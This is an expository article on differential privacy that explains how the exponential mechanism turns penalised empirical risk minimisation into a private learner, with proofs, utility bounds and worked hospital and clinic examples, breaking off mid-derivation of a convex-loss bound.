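# The exponential mechanism applied to penalised empirical risk minimisation: a general recipe for private learning

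## Learning from private records: the basic definitions

Private learning means fitting a statistical model to records about people under a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about any one of them from the published model. Penalised empirical risk minimisation fits a model by choosing the one with the lowest average loss on the data plus a penalty, which usually grows with the model's complexity. The exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007, releases a randomly drawn answer, with better answers more likely to be drawn. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined the two into a generic private learner for classification, regression, clustering and other tasks.

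A published model can reveal which patient groups it was trained on. LORIS is a logistic regression that estimates whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy from six facts, including age, cancer type and blood albumin. Anyone can enter values on a US government website and get a score. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, recovered the model's coefficients from these scores. They also trained many similar models on combinations of six public patient groups, then trained a classifier to identify, from a model's coefficients, which groups it was trained on. Given LORIS's published coefficients, the classifier gave a probability of 1.0000 for the group of 964 patients that the developers had used, and less than 0.001 for each other group. Given the noisier coefficients recovered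 from the website, it gave 0.99 for the right group but also, wrongly, 0.81 for a held-out part of the same dataset.

Small groups could be detected too. The team compared models fitted to the 964 patients with models fitted to the same patients plus 35 others with rare tumours. When they averaged many fits, as LORIS's developers had, the classifier detected the 35 from the coefficients every time; with single fits it was right 71% of the time. Detecting a group is easier than finding one person, because the attacker chooses among known groups. Still, presence in a dataset can itself be sensitive. As Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, anyone in the training data of an immunotherapy model has cancer.

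Coefficients can reveal records because they are calculated from every record. In the simplest case, where the coefficient is an average, someone who knows the exact average of 1,000 values and 999 of those values can find the last one by subtraction.

### Risk and penalty

A record z holds one person's data, such as six facts about a patient and whether the treatment worked. A dataset Z = (z₁, …, zₙ) holds n records. A model h belongs to a fixed set of allowed models and is often a vector of d coefficients. The loss l(h, z) measures how badly h does on record z. We assume the loss lies between 0 and 1 unless another range is given. Squared error satisfies this when outcomes and predictions both lie in [0, 1], but it has no upper bound without some limit on records and models.

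The empirical risk of a model is its average loss on the dataset, and the population risk is its expected loss on a new record from the same source:

R̂(h, Z) = (1/n) Σᵢ l(h, zᵢ)  and  R(h) = E[l(h, z)].

For statements about population risk, we assume that the n records are independent draws from one distribution. A model's excess risk, empirical or population, is its risk minus the lowest risk of any allowed model.

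A model with many coefficients can reach a low empirical risk by fitting accidents of the sample. Penalised empirical risk minimisation guards against this by adding a term that does not depend on the data:

F(h, Z) = R̂(h, Z) + gₙ(h).

The subscript indicates that the penalty can change with the size of the dataset. F is the penalised empirical risk, and the learner picks the h that minimises it.

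Ridge regression is linear regression with squared loss and the penalty gₙ(h) = (λ/2)‖h‖², where λ is a weight and ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty pulls all coefficients towards zero but usually makes none of them exactly zero. With the features in a matrix X and the outcomes in a vector y, the minimiser has a closed form, h = (XᵀX + (nλ/2)I)⁻¹Xᵀy. Sparse regression instead penalises the sum of absolute values, gₙ(h) = γ(|h₁| + … + |h_d|), which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so selects a few features. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used one penalty, the other, or a mixture in their LORIS-style models, and the attacks still worked.

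*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) starts from the same average loss plus penalty, but its privacy proofs require a penalty that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic in every direction. The ridge penalty meets both conditions, but the absolute-value penalty is not smooth, because it has a corner at zero, and not strongly convex, because its sides are straight.

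### Solving for a missing record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, extended the subtraction trick from averages to regressions. Their attacker knows the fitted model, the training method and every record but one. At the minimum of F the slope is zero in every direction. That slope is a sum of one term per record plus a term for the penalty, so the unknown record's term equals minus the sum of the others, which the attacker can compute. In linear, ridge and logistic regression, a record's term is its feature vector times the model's error on that record. If the model has an intercept, the first feature is a constant 1, so the first entry of the term is the error itself. Dividing the term by this entry gives the person's features exactly, and the attacker can then work out the outcome from the error. The attack works whether the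 model overfits or generalises well.

Few real attackers know 999 out of 1,000 records. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* and studied what an attacker can learn when a person asks for deletion and the owner refits the model without them. In ridge regression, the change in the coefficients, multiplied by the matrix that the closed-form solution inverts, is a multiple of the deleted person's features. The attacker can estimate that matrix from public data on the same population. On US census income data from three states, the method recovered deleted records almost perfectly. When the attacker had only one ridge model, a leading membership attack, which guesses whether a given person was in the data, did little better than chance.

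That last result suggests that one linear model, published once, puts the average person at low risk. But across seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues found patients whose membership an attacker could infer almost perfectly, even though success over all records stayed near chance. They studied neural networks with about 1.5 million parameters or more, and high-risk patients became more common as the networks grew, so the finding may not carry over to a regression like LORIS with 22 numbers. Still, the owner of a dataset can seldom know what an attacker already has or what else will be released later, so a useful guarantee has to hold regardless of both.

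### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and co-workers proposed such a guarantee in 2006. Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record: replace one person's record in Z with any other possible record, and the result Z′ is a neighbour of Z. A randomised algorithm A satisfies ε-differential privacy, or pure privacy, if for all neighbours Z and Z′ and every set S of possible outputs

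Pr[A(Z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(Z′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's random choices, and the bound must hold for every record, however unusual.

Suppose an attacker knows every record but one and thinks two values equally likely for the last. Seeing the output can raise the attacker's confidence in the right value from 50% to at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10, so the guarantee at ε = 10 gives almost no protection against this attacker.

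Large values of ε may still help protect privacy in practice. When Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained private versions of their logistic regressions, attacks on the coefficients identified patient groups correctly 52% of the time at ε = 1 and 64% at ε = 10, compared with 93% for an ordinary single fit. On the 964-patient group, the chance that a model ranked a random responder above a random non-responder was 0.74 without protection, 0.73 at ε = 10 and 0.58 at ε = 1. Random guessing would give 0.5.

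Approximate privacy, or (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small slack δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The slack needs to be far smaller than 1/n, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Dwork and Roth (2014) warn against values of that order for the same reason in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

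In the textbook, neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. Replacing a record is one removal followed by one addition, so an ε guarantee under this definition implies a 2ε guarantee under replacement.

A deterministic learner can meet the definition only if it ignores the data. To show this, Dwork and Roth take two datasets that give different outputs and change one into the other, one record at a time. At some step the output must change, so two neighbouring datasets give different outputs. An attacker who knows that the data are one of those two can tell from the output which one it is, and so learn the differing record. Exact penalised empirical risk minimisation is deterministic, so it is not private for any finite ε, however strong the penalty.

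The definition deliberately excludes some harms. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who never took part. Differential privacy does not count this as a leak, because the insurer would have learned the same without any particular smoker's record. The same issue arose in a dispute over a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Fredrikson and colleagues had asked whether an attacker could use the model to infer a patient's genetic marker. The review *Anonymization* includes McSherry's objection that dose and marker are correlated in the population and that the attacker already knew the dose, so it was unclear whether the model had leaked anything about the individual.

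Three properties make the definition easy to work with:

- Post-processing: no calculation on a private output, without further access to the data, can weaken its guarantee.
- Composition: releasing the outputs of an (ε₁, δ₁)-private and an (ε₂, δ₂)-private algorithm together is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-private.
- Group privacy: if an algorithm is ε-private for one record, it is kε-private for any k records together.

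Composition limits what an attacker can gain by comparing two releases, as in the deletion attack. It also explains why Pareja Monturiol and colleagues did not average their private models, although LORIS's developers had averaged ordinary ones. Averaging would have cancelled the noise and raised the effective ε. Under group privacy at ε = 1, the formal bound for a group of 35 patients is a factor of e³⁵, which is no protection. The low success of Pareja Monturiol and colleagues' attacks at that setting is therefore an experimental finding about those attacks and does not follow from the guarantee.

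### One number with Laplace noise

The sensitivity of a quantity q is the most it can change when one record changes: Δ = max |q(Z) − q(Z′)| over all neighbouring datasets Z and Z′. The average of n values in [0, 1] has sensitivity 1/n. If the loss lies in [0, 1], the penalised empirical risk of any fixed model has sensitivity at most 1/n, because the penalty is the same for both datasets and cancels.

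To release a single number privately, the Laplace mechanism adds random noise with density (1/2b)·exp(−|x|/b), a two-sided exponential curve around zero, and sets its scale to b = Δ/ε. The proof takes one line. For any output t, the ratio of the density under Z to the density under Z′ is

exp((|t − q(Z′)| − |t − q(Z)|)/b) ≤ exp(|q(Z) − q(Z′)|/b) ≤ exp(Δ/b) = e^ε,

where the first step is the triangle inequality and the second the definition of sensitivity.

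For the average of 1,000 values in [0, 1], the sensitivity is 0.001, so at ε = 1 the noise has scale 0.001. The noise exceeds t times its scale in absolute value with probability e⁻ᵗ, so the published average is off by more than 0.003 about 5% of the time. Sampling error can be much larger. If the values are drawn from a population that is half 0s and half 1s, the average of 1,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.016. An attacker who knows 999 of the values can try to recover the last one by subtraction, but must first multiply the published average by 1,000, which multiplies the noise as well. The noise then has scale 1, as wide as the whole range of possible values.

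### When the answer is a model

This works so well because one record among 1,000 can barely change an average. A learner, however, has to release a model, and changing one record can move the best model a long way.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the few data points that most affect published regressions. In one of these, from a trial of microcredit in Mexico with 16,561 households, the estimated effect of access to credit on business profit was −4.5. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4. The standard error was 5.9, so neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and a careful reader would have drawn no conclusion from the sign. But sensitivity concerns how far the released number can move, and removing a single household moved it by almost five.

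In sparse regression, replacing one record can change which variable the fitted model uses. Suppose there are two candidate models for predicting response to a drug, one using only gene 1 and the other only gene 2. Among 1,001 patients, only the first model is right for 501, and only the second is right for the other 500. If one of the 501 is replaced with a patient for whom only the second model is right, the second model has the lower risk. The coefficients jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), although each model's risk has changed by only 1/1,001. Noise large enough to hide the jump would overwhelm the coefficients, and more data would not help, since a near tie can occur in a dataset of any size. A strong ridge penalty limits how far the minimiser can move, which makes adding noise to the fitted model workable. Without one, a private learner needs another way to choose a model. The exponential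 mechanism chooses using the risks, which one record can hardly change, instead of the position of the minimum.

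## The recipe: sample a model in proportion to its penalised fit

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, faced the same problem in auctions. Their seller can supply unlimited copies of something that costs almost nothing to produce, such as a music file, and sets one price for everyone. Suppose 51 bidders would each pay up to $1 for a copy and another 50 would pay up to $0.50. A price of $1 brings in $51 and a price of $0.50 brings in $50.50, so $1 is best. If one of the 51 lowers their bid to $0.50, a price of $1 brings in only $50, and the best price drops to $0.50. Adding noise to that price could lose about half the revenue, because at $0.51 the 50 low bidders drop out and revenue falls to $26. But the revenue at any fixed price changes by at most $1 when one bidder changes their bid.

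McSherry and Talwar wanted privacy here mainly because it encourages honest bids. A bidder who can move the price has a reason to lie, and differential privacy limits how far one bid can shift the probabilities of the possible prices. Avigad's (2008) lecture slides on their paper, *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, show that if a bidder values every outcome between 0 and 1, a false bid can raise their expected value by at most e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 at ε = 0.1.

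### From prices to classifiers

McSherry and Talwar solved this by drawing the price at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the revenue. The general mechanism needs a score q(Z, r) for every output r and a base measure ν, which sets how much weight each output has before anyone looks at the data. Usually ν counts each output once if the list of outputs is finite, and is ordinary volume if the outputs are vectors of coefficients.

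In its original form, the mechanism draws r with density proportional to exp(ε·q(Z, r)) relative to ν. If replacing one record changes the score of any output by at most Δ, the draw is 2εΔ-differentially private, so ε is the privacy level only when Δ = 1/2. Later work mostly uses exp(ε·q(Z, r)/(2Δ)) instead, which gives ε-differential privacy. The privacy guarantee depends only on the score's sensitivity to the data, so the score may jump from one output to the next, as revenue does between prices of $0.50 and $0.51.

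Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, turned the exponential mechanism into the first general private learner. Their learner chooses from a finite list of classifiers and scores each one by minus the number of records it gets wrong. Changing one record changes that number by at most 1, so the learner picks a classifier with probability proportional to exp(−(ε/2) × mistakes). At ε = 1, each extra mistake multiplies a classifier's probability by 0.61, and ten extra mistakes multiply it by 0.007. Freund, Mansour and Schapire had earlier used similar exponential weights to average classifiers so that they would do better on new data.

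### The algorithm of Wang, Lei and Fienberg

Wang and colleagues replaced the count of mistakes with the penalised empirical risk F of any learning problem. F does not have to be convex or even continuous, and a model does not have to be a vector of numbers. The inputs are the dataset, the loss, the penalty gₙ, the set of allowed models and the privacy level ε. The algorithm then has three steps:

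1. Give each model h the score −F(h, Z).
2. Find a bound Δ on the sensitivity of this score.
3. Draw one model with density proportional to exp(−ε·F(h, Z)/(2Δ)), and release it.

The bound in step 2 must cover every allowed model and every possible record, not just those in the dataset, because a neighbouring dataset may contain any record. Wang and colleagues use (2/n) times the largest absolute value of the loss, which is 2/n for losses in [0, 1]. The factor of 2 covers the case where one record's loss is as far above zero as the other's is below it. Losses in [0, 1] are never negative, so 1/n is enough.

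*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) states the guarantee in terms of the length of the interval that contains the loss, which gives 1/n here. Wang and colleagues' formula also gives 1/n if one first subtracts 1/2 from every loss, which doesn't change how the models compare. Using 2/n is safe, but it halves the exponent, so the draw depends less on the data than the privacy level allows.

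The density is proportional to exp(−k·F(h, Z)), where k = ε/(2Δ). With Δ = 1/n, k is nε/2, so each record multiplies a model's weight by exp(−(ε/2)·l(h, zᵢ)), a factor between e^(−ε/2) and 1.

### Choosing among three models

Suppose a hospital wants to use data from its 200 patients to recommend one of three published models for predicting response to a drug. The models get 20, 24 and 40 patients wrong, so their errors are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. At ε = 1 and Δ = 1/200, k is 100 and the weights are exp(−10), exp(−12) and exp(−20). The mechanism is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose the first model as the second, and it will almost never choose the third.

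Now suppose the first model needs 40 measurements per patient and the others need five. Before seeing any results, the hospital decides to add a penalty of 0.03 to the first model's error. That model's penalised risk is then 0.13, and the second model becomes the more likely choice.

| Model | Error | Probability without penalty | Penalised risk | Probability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
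| Second | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.00004 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |

With the looser sensitivity of 2/n, k would be 50, and without the penalty the first model's probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. The hospital would choose less accurately for the same stated ε.

### Why the draw is private

The density of the released model relative to ν is

p(h | Z) = exp(−kF(h, Z)) / C(Z),  where C(Z) = ∫ exp(−kF(h, Z)) dν(h).

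C(Z) is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a finite list of models the integral is a sum. Let Z and Z′ be neighbours that differ in record i. Then for every model h

F(h, Z) − F(h, Z′) = (1/n)·(l(h, zᵢ) − l(h, zᵢ′)).

The penalty has cancelled, so the difference is at most Δ in absolute value.

The numerator gives the first factor. Since F(h, Z) is at least F(h, Z′) − Δ, and kΔ = ε/2,

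exp(−kF(h, Z)) ≤ e^(ε/2) · exp(−kF(h, Z′)).

The normalising constant gives the second. The same inequality holds with Z and Z′ swapped, and it holds at every h, so integrating both sides over all models gives

C(Z′) ≤ e^(ε/2) · C(Z),  or equivalently  1/C(Z) ≤ e^(ε/2) / C(Z′).

Multiplying the two bounds gives p(h | Z) ≤ e^ε · p(h | Z′). Integrating both sides over any set of models gives the inequality that defines pure privacy.

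Both factors of e^(1/2) are sometimes needed, one for a model's weight and one for the sum of the weights. Suppose that a hospital patient whom only the third model gets wrong is replaced by one whom only the third model gets right. The errors become 0.105, 0.125 and 0.195. Without the penalty, the third model's weight rises by a factor of e^(1/2), and the sum of the weights falls by almost the same factor. The third model's probability rises from about 4 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, a factor of 2.718, just under the limit of e. With the penalty on the first model, the factor is 2.717. The likelier models' probabilities hardly change in either case.

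If the normalising constant is the same for every dataset, the second factor disappears and the exponent can be twice as large. This is true of the Laplace mechanism, whose score for an output t is −|t − q(Z)|, because exp(−|t − q(Z)|/b) integrates to 2b for every q(Z). *Benefits and Pitfalls of the Exponential Mechanism with Applications to Hilbert Spaces* (2019) mentions that the factor of 2 is sometimes unnecessary, and that every differentially private mechanism is an exponential mechanism whose score is the logarithm of its own density. This equivalence shows how broad the family is but doesn't help in choosing a score. For strongly convex F, a separate argument gives a better exponent under approximate privacy.

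### The penalty as a prior

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight of a model splits into two parts:

exp(−kF(h, Z)) = exp(−k·gₙ(h)) · exp(−k·R̂(h, Z)).

The penalty does not depend on the data, so it can be absorbed into the base measure. Choosing a penalty is therefore the same decision as choosing a base measure. The penalty acts like a Bayesian prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each model is before the data come in, and the empirical risk term acts like the evidence. Dziugaite and Roy call the resulting distribution a Gibbs posterior when the base measure is a probability distribution.

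In the hospital example, the penalty multiplies the first model's weight by e⁻³, equivalent to a prior probability of 2.4% for the first model and 48.8% for each of the others. The first model fits the data better than the second, but this raises its relative weight only by a factor of e², so the second model is still more likely to be sampled.

A Gibbs posterior can use any loss, whereas an ordinary Bayesian posterior uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the record. If this loss lies in an interval of length B, a single draw from the ordinary posterior is 2B-differentially private. Reaching a smaller ε requires raising the likelihood to the power ε/(2B), which gives the data less weight. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013) also identifies the prior with the base measure, but obtains privacy by making the prior more concentrated,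 which impairs learning to some extent. The proof above does not rely on the prior for privacy, so the guarantee is ε whether the penalty is strong, weak or absent.

Common penalties correspond to standard priors. The ridge penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² gives each coefficient a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/(kλ). At n = 200, ε = 1 and λ = 0.1, the variance is 0.1, so the prior puts most coefficients between −0.6 and 0.6. The absolute-value penalty gives each coefficient a Laplace prior. The minimiser under this penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero, but a draw from the continuous density does not. For sparse models, Wang and colleagues run the algorithm twice, first to draw a small set of features and then to draw their coefficients. Under composition, the privacy losses of the two draws add up.

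The prior becomes sharper as k grows. Suppose the hospital had 2,000 patients and the same three error rates. With k = 1,000, the first model's lower error would multiply its odds against the second by e²⁰, but a penalty of 0.03 would divide them by e³⁰, and the mechanism would choose the second model with probability 0.99995. To keep the prior at its original strength, the hospital would have to cut the penalty to 0.003, and the mechanism would then choose the first model almost every time. Wang and colleagues therefore let the penalty shrink to zero as n grows. The schedule must not depend on the records, because choosing the weight that works best on them needs its own privacy protection.

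Physicists know the same formula as the Gibbs measure, which gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in each of its possible states. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) sets out the analogy: the score corresponds to minus the energy, and ε to the inverse of the temperature. The Gibbs measure also minimises a quantity called free energy, the expected energy minus the temperature times the entropy. For learning, let ν be a probability distribution and let p be any distribution over models. KL(p‖ν), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p is from ν and is zero only when they are equal. Writing p* for the distribution that the algorithm draws from,

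E_p[F(h, Z)] + (1/k)·KL(p‖ν) = (1/k)·KL(p‖p*) − (1/k)·log C(Z).

The last term does not depend on p, so the left-hand side is smallest when p = p*. The algorithm therefore also solves a penalised risk problem over distributions on models, with a penalty for moving away from the base measure ν. The weight on this penalty is 1/k, which equals 2/(nε) for losses in [0, 1]. It is large when privacy is strict or records are few, so the sampling distribution stays close to ν. As ε grows, the distribution concentrates on the models with the lowest F.

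### When the density does not exist

The algorithm requires C(Z) to be finite. It always is for a finite list of models, and also for a region of finite volume if the loss and the penalty are bounded. On an unbounded space, such as all vectors of d coefficients, a loss in [0, 1] without a penalty never gives a valid density, because every model has weight at least e^(−k) and the volume is infinite. Bounding the loss keeps the sensitivity low, but it also stops the weights from falling towards zero far from the best models. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a constant score on the real line.

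A penalty that grows fast enough keeps C(Z) finite. Since the loss is never negative, C(Z) is at most the integral of exp(−k·gₙ(h)), which equals (2π/(kλ))^(d/2) for the ridge penalty and (2/(kγ))^d for the absolute-value penalty with weight γ. A slowly growing penalty may not be enough. With gₙ(h) = c·log(1 + ‖h‖), the weights fall like ‖h‖^(−kc), and the integral is finite only if kc is greater than d. At c = 0.05 and k = 100, this allows up to four coefficients, and halving ε reduces the limit to two.

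For losses in [0, 1], C(Z) is also at least e^(−k) times the same integral. Whether the density exists therefore depends on the penalty, the base measure and k, but not on the records, so the owner can check this before looking at the data. With a ridge penalty on all vectors, the algorithm is valid and private, but Wang and colleagues' accuracy theorem does not apply, because it requires the penalty to be bounded over the whole set of models. Restricting the coefficients to a fixed bounded region bounds the penalty and keeps the algorithm valid and private.

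Some models are functions that no finite list of coefficients can describe. Spaces of such functions have no equivalent of ordinary volume, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the exponential mechanism cannot define a valid distribution on them. They suggest approximating the space with a finite-dimensional one. *Benefits and Pitfalls of the Exponential Mechanism with Applications to Hilbert Spaces* instead takes the base measure from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. If the loss lies in [0, 1] and there is no further penalty, C(Z) lies between e^(−k) and 1, so the density exists relative to that base measure.

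### Candidates that depend on the data

The proof assumes that the set of allowed models is the same for Z and Z′. If the hospital had fitted the three models to its own 200 patients, replacing one patient could change the set. A model could then have positive probability under one dataset and zero probability under its neighbour, which would violate ε-differential privacy for every finite ε.

Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, relax this under approximate privacy. They describe the exponential mechanism as a private counterpart of empirical risk minimisation and add a bonus for simplicity to the mechanism's score. In one of their examples, the learner has to find an unknown subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, from vectors labelled as inside or outside it. The candidates are the subspaces spanned by vectors in the data, and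 the score counts the vectors that a candidate contains. The bonus increases by 1 + (2/ε)·log(8/δ) for each dimension fewer.

Removing one vector can eliminate candidates. Each eliminated candidate has a partner one dimension smaller that stays on the list and contains all the same vectors except the removed one. The partner scores one point less but gets the bonus, so it is 8/δ times as likely to be drawn. No two eliminated candidates share a partner, so the total probability of drawing an eliminated candidate is at most δ/8, which approximate privacy allows.

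Moran and Yan used a more general version of this bonus to show that about d·log d examples are enough to privately learn any class of yes/no classifiers with Littlestone dimension d, where the best earlier bound grew roughly as d⁵. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes on a worst-case sequence of examples. Like Wang and colleagues' penalty, Moran and Yan's bonus favours simple models by an amount fixed in advance. But their privacy proof depends on the bonus, while Wang and colleagues' proof does not depend on the penalty.

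## Why the sampled model fits the data nearly as well as the best one

The exponential mechanism sometimes releases a model other than the best one. How much worse that model is likely to be depends on k, the multiplier in the density exp(−kF), and on how common good models are. The sublevel set S_t contains every model whose penalised empirical risk F is at most F* + t, where F* is the lowest value of F on the dataset. Under the base measure, S_t has size ν(S_t) and the whole set of allowed models has size ν(H).

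### Good models against bad ones

McSherry and Talwar proved a bound that holds for any score. For the penalised empirical risk it is

P[F(h, Z) ≥ F* + 2t] ≤ (ν(H)/ν(S_t)) · e^(−kt).

Every model with F ≥ F* + 2t has weight at most e^(−k(F*+2t)), so the total weight of these models is at most ν(H)·e^(−k(F*+2t)). Every model in S_t has weight at least e^(−k(F*+t)), so the normalising constant C(Z) is at least ν(S_t)·e^(−k(F*+t)). The probability of sampling a model with F ≥ F* + 2t is the total weight of those models divided by C(Z), so it is at most (ν(H)/ν(S_t))·e^(−kt).

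The mechanism succeeds when good models fill a large enough share of the space. Each bad model has a small weight, but there may be very many of them. Suppose one model in a million has an error of 0.1 and all the others have an error of 0.2. With 200 patients and ε = 1, k is 100, so each bad model has e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, of the weight of a good one. But the bad models outnumber the good ones by about a million to one, so the mechanism picks a good model only 2% of the time. Doubling the data to 400 patients squares the relative weight to e⁻²⁰, and the mechanism then picks a good model 99.8% of the time, even though the share of good models hasn't changed.

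The same proof works with thresholds t and s + t in place of t and 2t. For any s and t, the probability that F ≥ F* + s + t is at most (ν(H)/ν(S_t))·e^(−ks).

A bound on the average follows from the free-energy property in the previous section. Among all distributions p on models, the mechanism's own distribution has the smallest value of E_p[F] + (1/k)·KL(p‖ν), where ν is scaled to be a probability distribution. One competitor is the distribution that draws evenly from S_t. Its expected F is at most F* + t, and its divergence from ν is the logarithm of ν(H)/ν(S_t). Since the mechanism does at least as well as this competitor, and its own divergence is not negative,

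E[F] − F* ≤ t + (1/k) · ln(ν(H)/ν(S_t)).

### A million models

For a finite list of M models, let ν count each model once. The set S₀ contains at least the best model, so its share is at least 1/M. Taking t = 0 in the two-threshold version, the probability that the excess reaches s is at most M·e^(−ks). Setting this equal to a failure probability β and using k = nε/2, which applies to losses in [0, 1], gives an excess of at most

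2(ln M + ln(1/β))/(nε)

with probability at least 1 − β. With a million models, 10,000 records, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this is 2(13.8 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 0.0034. If the loss counts mistakes, the released model makes at most 33 more mistakes on the 10,000 records than the best of the million. The expected excess is at most (ln M)/k, or 0.0028.

The number of models matters little because the bound grows only with its logarithm. A billion models instead of a million would raise the 95% figure from 0.0034 to 0.0047. If M* models tie for the best score, the bound is tighter because ln M becomes ln(M/M*), which is why the theorem in the course slides *CS591 20* starts by defining the set of all answers that reach the top score.

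The same argument works when the score is not an average over all records. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) scores each model by its average loss on the worst fraction τ of records, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. One record among the worst nτ can change this average by up to 1/(nτ), so the effective number of records is nτ instead of n. At τ = 0.05, the million-model example behaves as if it had 500 records, and the 95% bound rises from 0.0034 to 0.067.

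That paper also proves that the excess risk cannot be much lower. For every M ≥ 2 and ε ≤ 1, it constructs M models and a set of possible data sources on which every ε-private learner that must return one of the M models has expected excess risk of at least a constant times log(2M)/(nτε), up to the cap set by the range of the loss. At τ = 1 the tail average is the ordinary average, so for some finite lists of models the exponential mechanism is within a constant factor of the best any private learner could do.

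### Models with continuous coefficients

When models are vectors of d numbers, a single best model has zero volume, so S₀ may have no share at all. A bound on the slope of F solves this. Suppose that F is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving a model by a distance r changes F by at most Lr, and that the allowed models form a convex region of diameter D. Let h* be the best model, and shrink the whole region towards it by a factor t/(LD). Convexity keeps the shrunken copy inside the region. Each point of the copy lies within t/L of h*, so its F is at most F* + t, and the copy is part of S_t. Shrinking by a factor s multiplies volume in d dimensions by s^d, so

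ν(S_t)/ν(H) ≥ (t/(LD))^d.

Good models may therefore fill only a tiny share of the space, but the logarithm of the inverse share is at most d·ln(LD/t), which is linear in the dimension. If the loss of each record varies by at most LD over the region, its sensitivity is LD/n after a shift explained below, and k = nε/(2LD). The volume bound then gives an excess of at most

(4LD/(nε)) · (d·ln(nε) + ln(1/β))

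with probability at least 1 − β, for any nε above 1 and β at or below 0.05. This has order d·log n/(nε).

Suppose a health service wants to site a clinic so as to minimise the average distance to 10,000 patients' homes, in a convex region 100 km across. Here a model is a point on the map, d is 2, and the loss is the distance from home to clinic, which has L = 1. The best point can be a patient's own home. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited*, warn that publishing such a point may reveal a record in full. At ε = 1, k is 50 per kilometre, and the formula gives an excess of at most 0.86 km with 95% probability. For the expected excess, taking t = d/k in the bound on the average gives

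(d/k) · (1 + ln(LDk/d)),

or 0.35 km.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for regions that need not be convex, as long as the region contains at least a fixed fraction of any small ball centred on one of its points. They list logistic regression, support vector machines, ridge regression and multi-layer neural networks as cases, provided that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz. For a large network, though, the bound can be too loose to be useful. The smallest medical networks that Knolle and colleagues studied have about 1.5 million parameters. At that size, even if LD were only 1, far below its value in real networks, the expected-excess formula at ε = 1 would fall to 0.1 only with about 150 million records.

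### The general condition

Finite lists and Lipschitz losses both satisfy a condition that Wang and colleagues call A2. It requires constants K and ρ such that, for all small enough t and large enough n,

E[ν(H)/ν(S_t)] ≤ K · (1/t)^ρ,

where the expectation is over datasets drawn from the source. Both K and ρ may grow with n, but log K + ρ·log n must grow more slowly than n. A finite list has K = M and ρ = 0. The shrinking argument gives K = (LD)^d and ρ = d, so ρ acts as a dimension: it measures how fast the good models disappear as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Nothing in the condition refers to slopes, convexity or even coordinates. It can also hold for some data sources and fail for others.

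Their Lemma 36 turns the condition into a guarantee. If the loss lies in [0, 1] and ε is less than log n, then

E[F] − E[F*] ≤ 9·[(ρ + 2)·log n + log K]/(nε).

The proof uses the looser sensitivity of 2/n, so k = nε/4, and sets t = 4[(ρ + 2)·log n + log K]/(nε). The excess is then at most 2t except with probability at most 1/n². The 2t accounts for 8 of the 9 units in the bound. The ninth covers the exceptions, which add at most about 1/n² on average because F is bounded.

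The lemma is general but loose. For a million models and 10,000 records at ε = 1, it gives 0.029, about ten times the 0.0028 found above. The looser sensitivity doubles the figure, splitting the excess into t and 2t doubles it again, and the term 2·log n is larger than the logarithm of the number of models. Wang and colleagues were studying which problems a private algorithm can learn at all, and they say their rates may be suboptimal.

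### Convex losses and the extra logarithm

The volume bound overestimates the weight of bad models. In the clinic example, it gives every site more than 2t above the minimum the weight of a site exactly 2t above it, though most of these sites are much worse. If F is convex, its slope along any line away from the minimum never decreases, so distant models must have much higher values of F, and a sharper bound that accounts for this removes the logarithm.

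The first draft of Bassily, Smith and Thakurta's paper, from April 2014, had a logarithm in its bound on excess risk. Bassily and colleagues removed it in the October version with a peeling argument. They cut the region into thin cones that start at the minimiser, then cut each cone into slices that each cover an equal step Γ in excess risk. By convexity, no slice from the third onwards is thicker than the one before, so the i-th slice has at most (i − 1)^d times the volume of the second. But its weight per unit of volume falls exponentially in i. Once Γ is about d/k, this decay outweighs the growth in volume, and the far slices have almost no total weight.

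A shorter proof gives a better constant. Let u(h) = F(h) − F* be the excess of a model, let F be convex on a convex region, and define

I(k) = ∫ exp(−k·u(h)) dh.

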